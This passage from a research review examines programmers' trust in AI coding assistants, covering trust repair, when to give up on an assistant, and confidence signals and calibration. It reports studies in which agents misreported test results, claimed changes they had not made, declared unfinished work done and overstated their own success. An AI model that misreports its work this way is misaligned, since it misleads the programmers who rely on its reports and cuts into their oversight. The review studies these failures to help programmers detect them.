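None of these experiments showed programmers the same confident false claim from an AI and from a colleague. The closest programming experiments varied whether participants were told that a human or a machine had written a code repair, but the partner made no claims that turned out to be false. How far the other results apply to programming depends on several differences between the tasks.

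Participants in the betting game learned the truth after every answer, but a programmer may discover a false claim weeks later, or never. Errors she never discovers can't lower her trust, and right answers she never checks shouldn't restore it. In Maehigashi and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered more for the sums, which participants could do well without help, than for the facial expressions. One reason may be that they could see for themselves that the partner was right again. If so, trust in a coding assistant should recover faster for claims that are easy to check, such as whether a program compiles, than for claims about why a server failed.

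The simulated AI also attached a number to each answer, so people could learn how reliable the number was. A coding assistant makes most of its claims in the same confident wording, and a programmer who stops believing that wording can judge a claim only by its subject. Her distrust may therefore spread more widely than distrust did in the game.

The human partners in the laboratory were strangers, or just a label and a picture. Real colleagues have a shared history and will keep working together, which gives them reasons to forgive an error, or at least to seem to forgive it. Trust in a colleague is therefore probably more resilient than trust in a stranger. But that shared history could also make one confident falsehood feel like a betrayal, which rarely happens with a program.

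The finding that confident errors damage trust beyond the false claim itself probably transfers best to programmers, because it doesn't depend on comparing an AI with a human. The claim that programmers will lose more trust in an AI than in a colleague after an error has much less support, since even laboratory results vary.

### Apologies, explanations and corrected work

After a mistake, a partner can try to regain trust by apologising. In *AI Apology*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2023, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list twelve components of an apology and illustrate them with a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book. The waiter says sorry, accepts the blame, explains that he was looking at his phone, promises to put it away and offers to replace the book. The final component, demonstration, is actually putting the phone away and replacing the book. An apology can comfort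 the other person, reaffirm a standard of behaviour, and explain what went wrong and what to expect in future.

Programmers can work with an agent they don't like, but they need to know whether it can do the job, and an AI's apology seems to help least with that. Harland and colleagues report that early studies of apologies had mixed results. In one, an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore people's belief in its intelligence.

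Other experiments found that trust can be repaired, although it is often unclear what repaired it. De Visser and colleagues found that human-like repair behaviour largely erased the differences in trust between their computer, avatar and human advisers. In Guo's experiment, the partner apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Trust then returned to its starting level for the robot but not quite for the human. Every participant received all three forms of repair, so the experiment can't show which one helped, or whether a round without mistakes would have been enough. In Maehigashi and colleagues' study, the partners never apologised, but trust in them recovered once they started giving right answers again.

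Trust in the human in Guo's experiment had started higher, so it had further to climb. But a failure may also have effects that good performance doesn't remove. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), a study of online health consultations, argues that rebuilding trust is harder than building it because a failure also causes negative feelings and fear of further harm.

In Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, knowing why an aid might err made people trust it more, even when it was unreliable. A coding agent can fluently explain its own mistake within seconds, but the explanation may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' cases, agents sometimes presented a guess as the established cause of a fault. Programmers therefore need to check an agent's account of why it misreported the tests.

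A promise or an apology is evidence of change only if partners who won't change are less likely to offer one. This is at least partly true of colleagues. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and a colleague who promises to run all the tests and then doesn't will lose standing with the team. The colleague will also normally remember the incident next week. Some people apologise easily and never change, so an apology doesn't guarantee better behaviour, but it is some evidence of it.

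An assistant loses nothing by apologising, and its underlying model doesn't learn from the conversation. It may well act differently for a while within the session, because the exchange remains in the text the model works from. A new session starts without the correction unless the product or the programmer has saved it somewhere the assistant will read. An agent that promises to run the full test suite from now on may have no record of that promise the next morning.

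A demonstrated correction is better evidence from either partner, as long as the programmer is clear about what it proves. If the web shop's agent runs all 300 tests, adds one that double-clicks "Pay", and shows a single charge, she has good reason to believe that this bug is fixed. She has learned much less about whether the agent's next report will be accurate. To judge that, she would need to have checked a series of later reports, or to know that the agent now works differently, for example that it cannot finish a task until the full set of tests has run.

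## Correcting, persisting with or abandoning the assistant

A programmer who catches a false claim can tell the assistant it was wrong, try a different approach, or do the work herself. The right choice depends on how much doubt the false claim casts on the assistant's other claims, which is hard to judge in the middle of a failing task.

### Getting a false claim corrected

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, divides pushback into correcting the agent, rejecting what it did, interrupting it, and redirecting it to another approach. Tang and colleagues could see how the problem ended in only 1,504 (9.33%) of the episodes they found in session logs. Of these, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.52% with the developer taking over, and 2.99% with the agent correcting itself unprompted. Takeovers must be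 more common, because the logs miss repairs that developers make without comment.

One objection is often not enough to resolve the problem. Yang and colleagues examined what followed the user's challenge in 286 of their cases, in all of which the agent had admitted the error. Users needed a mean of 4.29 turns and a median of three to deal with the problem, and about one case in ten took nine or more. The agent worked on the problem for a median of 5.57 minutes and a mean of 12.71. These figures exclude the user's time spent reading, testing and typing, so they don't show how much human time a false claim takes.

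The extra turns are needed partly because a false claim may already have spread. One agent reported that a project had 14 pending to-do items when it had 10. After the user queried the number, the agent had to correct both its answer and a status file. The correction then went through a pull request before it reached the user's copy. A first repair can also fail. The agent that had uploaded its work to the wrong repository tried pushing to a different branch name, which changed nothing, before it discovered that the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project.

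Users were also unhappier in these exchanges. Yang and colleagues classified 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first challenges, the figure was still 30.71%. But the comparison messages came from ordinary work, and broken software annoys people even when the agent hasn't misreported anything. A better comparison would be with sessions in which the agent warned that its fix might not work and the fix then failed.

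Dissatisfied users often kept helping the agent. One rebuilt the program, tried it on fresh data and told the agent that the program was "broken still". Another offered to move the session to a Windows computer, where the agent could reproduce the fault. Annoyance is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has stopped relying on an agent.

### Giving up in the middle of a task

In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) watched 26 people use ChatGPT to reproduce a web page with a chart, a table and a working form. Twenty-one were students, most with little web development experience, and five were professional developers. Participants had no time limit and no training in phrasing requests. The students used GPT-4 and the professionals used GPT-4o, both now old models.

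When an answer failed, participants most often broke the task into smaller steps (23% of their responses to failures) or rephrased the request without adding information (18%). They debugged the code by hand in 15% of cases and pointed out ChatGPT's mistake in another 15%. Tie and colleagues report that 17 of the 26 participants eventually abandoned ChatGPT, while seven settled for results they found unsatisfactory.

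The researchers counted participants as having abandoned ChatGPT if they said afterwards that they had wanted to give up on it at any point. They say they checked these answers against the recordings, looking, for example, for a point where the person stopped sending prompts. Elsewhere they describe the same 17 people as having had moments when they wanted to stop, so the figure may include some who carried on. Most participants still rated ChatGPT as helpful overall. The study didn't follow them after the session, so it doesn't show whether any of them stopped using ChatGPT for good.

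Tie and colleagues used logistic regression to examine which factors were associated with abandonment. The odds of abandonment, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, were 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones, and about three times as high with partially helpful answers. The probabilities differ by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of people would give up after helpful answers, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 11 gives a probability of about 73%.

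Bad answers plausibly drive people away, but the figure of "11 times" is doubtful. The researchers classed an answer as unhelpful if the participant deleted all of its code or started again, which is already close to giving up. The model's 302 observations also come from only 26 people, each of whom answered the question about giving up once for the whole session.

Each additional prompt was associated with 17% lower odds of abandonment (16% when calculated from the paper's coefficient). For someone with a 50% chance of giving up, that would mean a chance of about 45%. People who quit early have less time to send prompts, so this doesn't show that sending another prompt makes people more persistent.

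Persistence wasn't always sensible either. One professional gave up on the assistant after four failed attempts and found a useful tutorial online. Another participant failed ten times, blamed themselves and didn't look for an alternative. There was no significant link between abandonment and how well people completed the page, so the study gives no reason to treat giving up as a failure.

Effort may matter as much as the number of errors. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), some participants tried the AI's suggestions one by one, and others steered it towards their own theory of the bug. Both groups had almost no direct success and often quit, typically after two unsuccessful sessions that took a lot of work.

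### The same task with a newer model

Tie and colleagues repeated the study with six professional developers using GPT-5.1. The newer model could produce nearly the whole page from a screenshot, but it still had trouble with follow-up requests. When participants asked for a small change, ChatGPT often rewrote much of the code, and it sometimes claimed to have made changes when the code was identical. "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets," one developer said. The researchers counted 15 cases in which rewording a request made no difference, compared with 16 among the original 26 participants.

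The six used the same strategies as the earlier participants, and four turned to outside sources. The researchers found similar reasons for giving up but don't report how many of the six gave up. The replication therefore shows that the old problems can still occur with a newer model, but not whether people abandon it less often.

All these participants used a chat window. A coding agent avoids some of the difficulties because it can find the right file and edit it directly, but it also reports on work that the user hasn't watched. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

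Correction can be difficult even with better models. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested agents with a simulated user who revealed requirements gradually and asked for revisions. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as they did working alone from a full description. They still recovered most of what the user wanted, so correcting them was often worthwhile even when the final result failed.

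### How trust changes over days and months

Programmers' trust can rise or fall as they gain experience with an assistant. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot. After a lecture on the tool, the students spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. At the end, 39.4% said their trust had risen during the project, 36.6% that it had fallen, and 23.9% that it hadn't changed.

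Students whose trust in Copilot rose mentioned correct code most often (57%), and those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code most often (54%). The two groups may simply have seen different results. Among students whose trust didn't change, 29% said Copilot had performed as they expected. But many students in all three groups said that Copilot needed a competent programmer, usually because they had to do part of the work themselves.

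Most of this is not visible in the average, because agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" only went from 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale during the project, a difference small enough to be chance. The study didn't measure how accurate Copilot was for each student, so we can't tell from it whose trust became better calibrated. The assignment also required students to use Copilot, so they could not abandon it.

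Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In that time, 82% changed their combination of AI tools, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9, but how often they used AI hardly changed. This suggests that people who lose confidence in one assistant may move to another instead of giving up AI. However, the analysis included only people who were using AI assistants at both times, so it left out anyone who had quit. Some engineers may also have switched because new products came out during those months.

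### When a check is worth making

After an error, a programmer must decide which of the assistant's later claims to check. She can compare the expected loss if she checks a claim with the expected loss if she doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *L* the loss from missing a false claim, *c* the effort of a check in the same units as *L*, and *d* the chance that a check catches a false claim.

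Without a check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, she pays *c* and still misses some false claims, so her expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of false claims, and missing one wastes 60 minutes. These numbers, and those in the calculations below, are illustrative. A programmer should check a claim if it has more than a 6.25% chance of being false (3 ÷ (0.8 × 60)). If a miss wastes only 15 minutes, the threshold is 25%.

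*L* should include the harm to customers and colleagues as well as the programmer's repair time. It should leave out work she would have to do even if she caught the error immediately, such as writing a working fix.

### How much one error should matter

Suppose a programmer thinks that about 10% of the agent's claims of a certain kind are false, but she isn't sure of the rate. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent this uncertainty. Beta(2, 18) treats her knowledge as equivalent to having checked 20 claims and found 2 false. When she catches another false claim, the distribution becomes Beta(3, 18), and her estimate rises from 2/20, or 10%, to 3/21, or 14.3%. Laplace's rule works the same way but starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure.

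Neither of her decisions changes. When a miss loses her 60 minutes, she was already right to check with an estimate of 10%. When it loses her 15 minutes, her new estimate of 14.3% is still well below the 25% threshold, and it would take five false claims in a row to push it above. The error would matter more if her estimate were close to a threshold. If a miss lost her 30 minutes, the threshold would be 12.5%, and this one error would make checking worthwhile.

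The error also means she should keep checking high-stakes claims for longer. Before it, 13 true claims in a row would have brought her estimate of the assistant's error rate below 6.25%. Now it takes 28, counting only claims she has checked.

A false claim can sometimes reveal much more than the slightly higher error rate this calculation assumes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent can't run the tests in this project, perhaps because it lacks access to a database, and that 60% of its claims about tests are false if it can't run them and 2% if it can. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be unable to run the tests, and 60 of those would make a false claim the first time. Of the 900 that could run them, 18 would.

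Before any error, the chance of a false claim is 7.8% (78 in 1,000). After one false claim, the chance that the agent can't run the tests is about 77% (60 in 78), and the chance that its next claim about tests is false rises to about 47% (0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 2%).

| | Uncertain error rate | Possible hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false claim before the error | 10% | 7.8% |
| Chance after one caught error | 14.3% | About 47% |
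| Check if a miss costs 60 minutes? | Yes, before and after | Yes, before and after |
| Check if a miss costs 15 minutes? | No, before and after | Only after the error |

In the second case, the programmer is right to lose trust sharply after a single error. Her reaction can look like algorithm aversion, but her situation differs from that of the participants in those experiments, who dropped a forecasting model that remained more accurate than the alternative. Whether such a loss of trust is justified depends on whether the error is an ordinary slip or a sign that something is broken.

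She can often find out which it is. For example, she could add a test that is bound to fail and see whether the agent reports the failure. If she finds that the agent can run the tests, her estimate falls to 2%, lower than before the error. If she doesn't check, the agent would have to make two correct claims in a row before her estimate fell below 25%.

### Do errors share a cause?

Real errors do seem to cluster. Of the work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, 23% had at least two unfaithful claims. If such claims had been spread randomly across similar reports, with the same share of reports having none, only about 8% would have had two or more. Longer reports contain more claims, which must explain some of the clustering.

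Problems also tend to recur across sessions. Tang and colleagues found that developers who objected to something in one session had a 51.9% chance of objecting in the next session on the same project, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Each type of problem, including inaccurate self-reporting, tended to recur. The agent may not be the cause, since some code is hard for any agent to work on and some developers complain more. Whatever the cause, a programmer who stays on the same project has reason to watch for more errors after seeing one.

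The same reasoning applies to a human colleague, who might also have run the tests on the wrong version of the code. But a colleague can usually explain what happened, and one colleague's mistake is weak evidence about the rest of the team. A missing permission or a faulty setting affects every agent session with the same setup, so a false report from one agent may give the programmer's teammates reason to check their own agents' reports too.

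Knowing that agents fail doesn't necessarily make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes developers careless.

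### Choosing what to do next

Before she continues, the programmer should recheck earlier claims of the same kind. If the agent may be unable to run the tests, the 47% applies to its earlier unchecked test reports in that project as much as to the next one. She has less reason to recheck its statements about syntax, because that fault wouldn't affect them. It makes sense to start with claims that other work already relies on, such as a test report she relied on when she merged a change yesterday.

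If the agent is sound but the task was too large, the programmer can narrow the task. *ChatGPT* (2026) studied people changing unfamiliar code. One participant broke the task down, worked through it methodically with the AI and succeeded. Another gave the AI vague instructions almost at once, delegated most of the coding and failed. Two cases are weak evidence, and the participants may have differed in skill. Tie and colleagues found that smaller steps often led to clearer and more complete answers, but that ChatGPT sometimes failed to account for how the pieces fitted together. Narrower tasks also make claims about finished work easier to check, because each claim covers less.

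Changing the tool or how it works can be better than repeating a failed request. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) tested a coding model that received the test results after each failed attempt. The model solved 10 to 17 more of 225 exercises when it switched to a slower reasoning mode after four quick attempts than when it made ten quick attempts. Programmers can also start a fresh session, and 37% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they often do so when a session has become too long or confused. Neither helps if the problem is in the setup, because a new model without access to the database can't run the tests either.

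The programmer can also stop using the assistant for this task. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. According to *Vibe coding* (2025), even people who program mainly by conversing with an AI often return to their own debugging methods when errors occur.

Suppose the programmer could fix the double charge herself in 40 minutes, and each further attempt with the agent takes 10 minutes, including the check. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, she can expect to need two attempts, or 20 minutes, and should continue. If the failures so far have convinced her that the chance is only 20%, she can expect to need five attempts, or 50 minutes, and should do the work herself. The half hour she has already lost shouldn't affect the decision. Even if she stops here, the agent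 may still save her time on other tasks where it succeeds more often or where she can check its claims in seconds.

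## Signals that show the assistant may be wrong

The rule for deciding when to check depends on *p*, the chance that a claim is false. So far the programmer could estimate *p* only from the assistant's record. An uncertainty signal, a cue in the interface that shows how likely the output is to be wrong, could give her a separate estimate for each claim. If her threshold is 25%, she would accept a claim marked as 5% likely to be false and check one marked 40%. Shah and colleagues cite interviews in which Wang and colleagues listed a display of confidence in each suggestion among the things GitHub Copilot lacked.

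The score used to signal that the assistant may be wrong can come from the probabilities the model computes as it generates text, the agreement among several answers to the same request, a confidence rating the model generates, or a separate model that predicts errors.

### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens it chose had probabilities *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, there are two common ways to score the whole output:

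average token probability = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) ÷ *n*

total probability = *t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have an average probability of 0.77 and a product of 0.41. The product shrinks as the output gets longer, so even a hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a product of only 0.37.

Both scores measure how expected the text is, not whether the code works. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a buggy line that GPT-3.5 wrote with an average token probability of 91%. Across thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed their tests.

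An invented function name can easily get a high probability. Suppose a payments library has functions called `create_charge` and `refund_charge`, but the one that cancels a charge is called `void_charge`. A model might give `cancel_charge` a probability of 0.9 because it fits the pattern, although it doesn't exist. When the model then names a new variable, `total`, `amount` and `order_total` would all work, so the most probable of them might get only 0.3. A tool that marked improbable tokens would flag the harmless variable and miss the invented function.

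Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) report in *HiLDe* that, while they were building a completion tool, their model's uncertainty was often high for variable names and debug messages, which hardly matter, and low for popular library functions that were wrong for the job. Work reports probably have the same problem. "All tests pass" is a very common way to end a report, so a model is likely to give those words a high probability whether or not the tests passed.

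### Measuring calibration error

To find out whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

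Here is an invented example with 100 claims.

| Confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 25, or 18 points. This assistant is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group.

The measure has a well-known weakness. Of these 100 claims, 63 are right, and an assistant that attached "63%" to every one of them would have a calibration error of zero while telling the programmer nothing about which to doubt. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They compare it with the score for always giving the overall rate, which is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233:

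skill score = (0.233 − Brier score) ÷ 0.233

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one that always gives the overall rate has a score of 0. The assistant in the table has a Brier score of 0.266 and a skill score of −0.14, so its numbers are less accurate than the overall rate alone. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

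### What rescaling can and cannot mend

Inflated confidence numbers can be rescaled to realistic ones. Platt scaling, the usual method, fits a curve to past answers whose correctness is known. In the example, ideal rescaling would turn 55% into 50%, 75% into 60% and 95% into 70%. The calibration error would fall to zero, but the skill score would rise only to 0.03. The claims would then be rated 50%, 40% and 30% likely to be false, so a programmer who checks any claim with more than a 25% chance of being false would still check every one. Rescaling can't separate a right claim from a wrong one that started with the same number.

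Spiess and colleagues found similar results with real code. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now obsolete, on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Rescaling the models' confidence scores cut the average calibration error from 32 points to 3. In many cases, it did this by moving all the scores towards the overall success rate, which the researchers call "bucket collapse". The best skill score after rescaling was 0.15.

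Rescaling also needs correct labels for dozens or hundreds of past answers, and the curve may not transfer to other work. A curve fitted to one set of function-writing tasks worked nearly as well on another. But when a curve fitted to line completion was applied to function writing, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than ignoring the signal.

More recent models have the same problem. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models, all much smaller than the ones behind current assistants. On one set of short programming tasks, the average token probability of failing programs was only about one percentage point below that of passing programs. On a harder set with many library calls, two of the models were more confident when they failed. CodeLlama averaged 95.6% on failing programs and 94.3%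 on passing ones. Rescaling cut its Brier score on that set from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was about 0.001, which means the rescaled confidence was barely better than predicting the average pass rate for every program.

The signal helped on introductory tasks, where keeping only the quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs with the highest average probability raised the pass rate from 65.9% to 80%. On the harder set, none of the model's most confident tenth passed, although 8.2% of all its programs did. A team that chose a cut-off on the easy tasks and applied it to the hard ones would have accepted the wrong programs.

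Further training doesn't necessarily fix this. When Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, both became more confident in their failing programs. Only one also became somewhat better at telling failures from successes.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same thing several times and see what changes. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, generate a main answer and five variants. If three of the five variants keep a token, its confidence is 60%. The method works even when the model's provider hides token probabilities, but the extra answers cost money.

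Comparing repeated answers doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Some mistakes are stable even across models: Churilov found that five different models all invented the same 104 package names. People also misread agreement. In an experiment by Anaya González and colleagues, some participants used an ordinary assistant that could show up to five alternative completions. Several of them saw the same pattern repeated and took it for "standard procedure" or the default. For storing passwords, the assistant suggested only one method and used it insecurely, and every solution written with the assistant stored passwords insecurely.

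### Asking the assistant how sure it is

The simplest signal is the assistant's own estimate of whether its work is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly for coding agents. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 demanding tasks from real software projects. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished change, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

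| Model | Average estimate after the work | Tasks actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three were leading models at the time, but newer models have replaced them and may judge themselves better. The three models were more prone to overestimate their success than to underestimate it. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the likelihood of success at 70% or above, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%.

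Seeing the finished work didn't clearly improve the models' estimates of whether it had succeeded. For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better, though the differences could be chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solver would have to know an obscure setting name that it couldn't look up. A second agent estimated 82% after reading the finished change, which looked tidy but failed. This resembles the way programmers accept output that looks right.

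Doubt during the work was no more useful as a warning. Claude's estimates fell during 97% of tasks, and on average they fell somewhat further in tasks that succeeded (46 points) than in tasks that failed (38 points). Agreement between models was also unreliable. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

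Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before it gave a number helped most. In one task, an agent that was asked whether a one-line fix was correct put the chance at 85%. The agent told to look for bugs first noticed that a later step would still drop the new field, and put the chance at 25%. The fix failed. Over all tasks, this instruction cut Claude's calibration error from 37 points to 24 and GPT's from 42 to 30, but each review cost a little over twice as much.

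The two improvements may have different causes. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for successful tasks and 12 for failed ones, so the instruction lowered the estimates overall without better separating successes from failures. Simply rescaling the estimates worked better. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, which would be a real improvement in separating the two, but with 100 tasks it could be due to chance.

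*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models systematically overestimated the chance that their code was secure, whether the researchers measured confidence by the models' stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples. A team that accepted code whenever the model's confidence that it was secure was at least 80% would therefore accept some insecure code.

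Giving a model permission to refuse doesn't solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". In their main example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. The model answered anyway, with a program that checked for a sum of two squares.

### A separate model that predicts errors

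The last source of these signals is a model trained to spot the parts of an answer that will need changing. Gros and Devanbu collected code written by GPT-4o and had stronger models make the smallest repair that passed the tests. They then trained a small add-on, called a probe, to predict which lines the repair would change. The probe uses the internal numbers that a much smaller model produces when it processes the same code, rather than GPT-4o's own.

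They tested all four sources on the same code. The table gives skill scores for predicting which lines needed repair.

| Source of the number | All tasks, raw | All tasks, rescaled | Tasks from real projects, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

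Token probability was the weakest signal on the full set of tasks, even after rescaling. The probe was the only source with useful raw numbers, but its score fell when it was trained only on textbook-style problems and tested on tasks from real projects. Some of its success on the full set may have come from detecting which tasks belonged to a hard collection. Agreement among samples was clearly best for the real projects. A company that builds a signal into an assistant therefore has to test it on the kind of code its customers write. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Nobody used these numbers to make decisions, so the scores don't show whether programmers would benefit from them.

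### Highlighting improbable code and highlighting likely edits

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on whether such signals help programmers. Thirty employees of a large US technology company each fixed three flawed completions written by Codex, with ten minutes for each. One completion had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers would probably edit. The researchers varied which task came with which kind of highlight and kept the total amount of highlighting about equal.

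To predict the edits, the researchers had earlier asked six other programmers per task to fix the same completions, and marked every token that at least four of the six changed.

| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

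Highlighting improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit. People who saw likely edits highlighted finished significantly sooner, by about 10%, than people who saw improbable tokens highlighted. Compared with people who saw no highlights, they added significantly fewer characters and also finished sooner, though the difference in time fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). It is therefore fair to say that highlighting likely edits reduces effort, but a benefit to correctness is unproven because the differences in tests passed could have been chance.

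Highlighting the likely-edit tokens led programmers to change more of them. They left 53.5% of these tokens unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference, as programmers left 76.8% unchanged without highlights and 73.9% with them. Programmers evidently don't change code that looks fine to them just because it has a coloured background.

The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70% of people ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% when the likely edits were marked. A bigger problem is that the predictions came from people who had already fixed the same code, an advantage no product could have for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could train a general version on the edits their users make every day, but such a model would learn only from mistakes that people notice. In Kaufman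 and Murali's experiment, only 10% of participants spotted the wrong assertion about repeated list elements, so a model trained on their edits would have left it unmarked.

HiLDe, a 2025 tool by Anaya González and colleagues, starts from token probabilities but uses a second language model to judge whether the alternatives at each point would change how the program behaves. The tool highlights only the points where the model judges that they would. Clicking on one opens a list of alternatives with a short explanation of each, and choosing one rewrites the code that follows.

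Eighteen people, most of them students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool that used the same underlying model. Their code had 2.67 vulnerabilities on average with HiLDe and 3.89 without it, a significant reduction of 31%. They took about 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe and 36 with the ordinary tool. They deliberately repaired insecure suggestions 42 times, 71% of them with HiLDe. Yet they were about equally confident in their solutions with both tools.

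This is encouraging, but HiLDe combined highlights, alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Both experiments tested code completion in the editor, and there appears to be no comparable experiment with chat or coding agents, where the programmer reads prose about code she may never open. Highlighting tokens in a message like "Fixed the double charge" would tell her little about what to do next.

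### Hedges and fuller explanations

In chat and in work reports, the natural way for an assistant to signal that it may be wrong is through its wording. Anaya González and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others (a different team from the one that studied corrective AI), which found that people accept fewer of a language model's wrong answers when it expresses uncertainty in plain language.

A hedge can warn a programmer about a wrong answer, but it can also put her off a right one. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 30. If it hedges at random, about 6 of the hedged answers are wrong and 24 are right, so a programmer who rejects every hedged answer loses four right answers for each error she avoids. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong and 15 are right, she loses one right answer for each error she avoids. Hedges are useful to the extent that they single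 out wrong answers, which general suspicion does not do.

The wording that models currently use doesn't seem to signal reliably when they may be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite several studies in which the uncertainty a model expressed did not track whether its statements were true, and another in which a separate model's confidence estimates were often better calibrated than the model's own words. The agent's statement that a plugin "should start normally", written just before the plugin hung, fits this pattern. Programmers can't easily correct for the problem themselves because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, users tend to overestimate what language models know.

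Unlike signals that the assistant may be wrong, explanations tend to raise trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people rated their trust in an AI reviewer at 3.99 out of 5 when it tied a full justification to each specific code change, and at 3.41 when it gave little or no explanation. The study measured only reported trust, not whether people accepted more of the reviewer's good advice, more of its bad advice or both. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments on other decision aids, which found that explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right. Until someone measures acceptance of both good and bad advice in programming, programmers would do better to check a fuller explanation than to treat it as a reason to believe the AI.

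### Choosing what to mark

After the highlighting tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed their participants other designs. Participants disliked a single score for the whole completion. One said the score changed nothing, because any code that might be wrong still has to be debugged. Another said a low score would make them "trash the entire thing" and write the code themselves. Such blanket suspicion leads a programmer to discard twenty good lines because of doubt about one. Several participants wanted scores for lines or blocks instead, and a person can also judge whether code of that size does its job.

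Participants almost unanimously rejected exact percentages, which they found distracting and hard to interpret. Many preferred darker and lighter shading. This complicates giving the programmer *p* for every claim, but the tool could apply the threshold for her and mark only the claims worth checking. It would need a rough estimate of the harm a missed error would do, because a wrong button label and a wrong charge to a customer shouldn't have the same threshold.

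When a tool highlights too much code, people ignore the highlights. One participant remembered a highlight every two or three lines and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Early trials of HiLDe showed the same problem, so its developers adjusted the tool until it marked only a handful of points in each completion.

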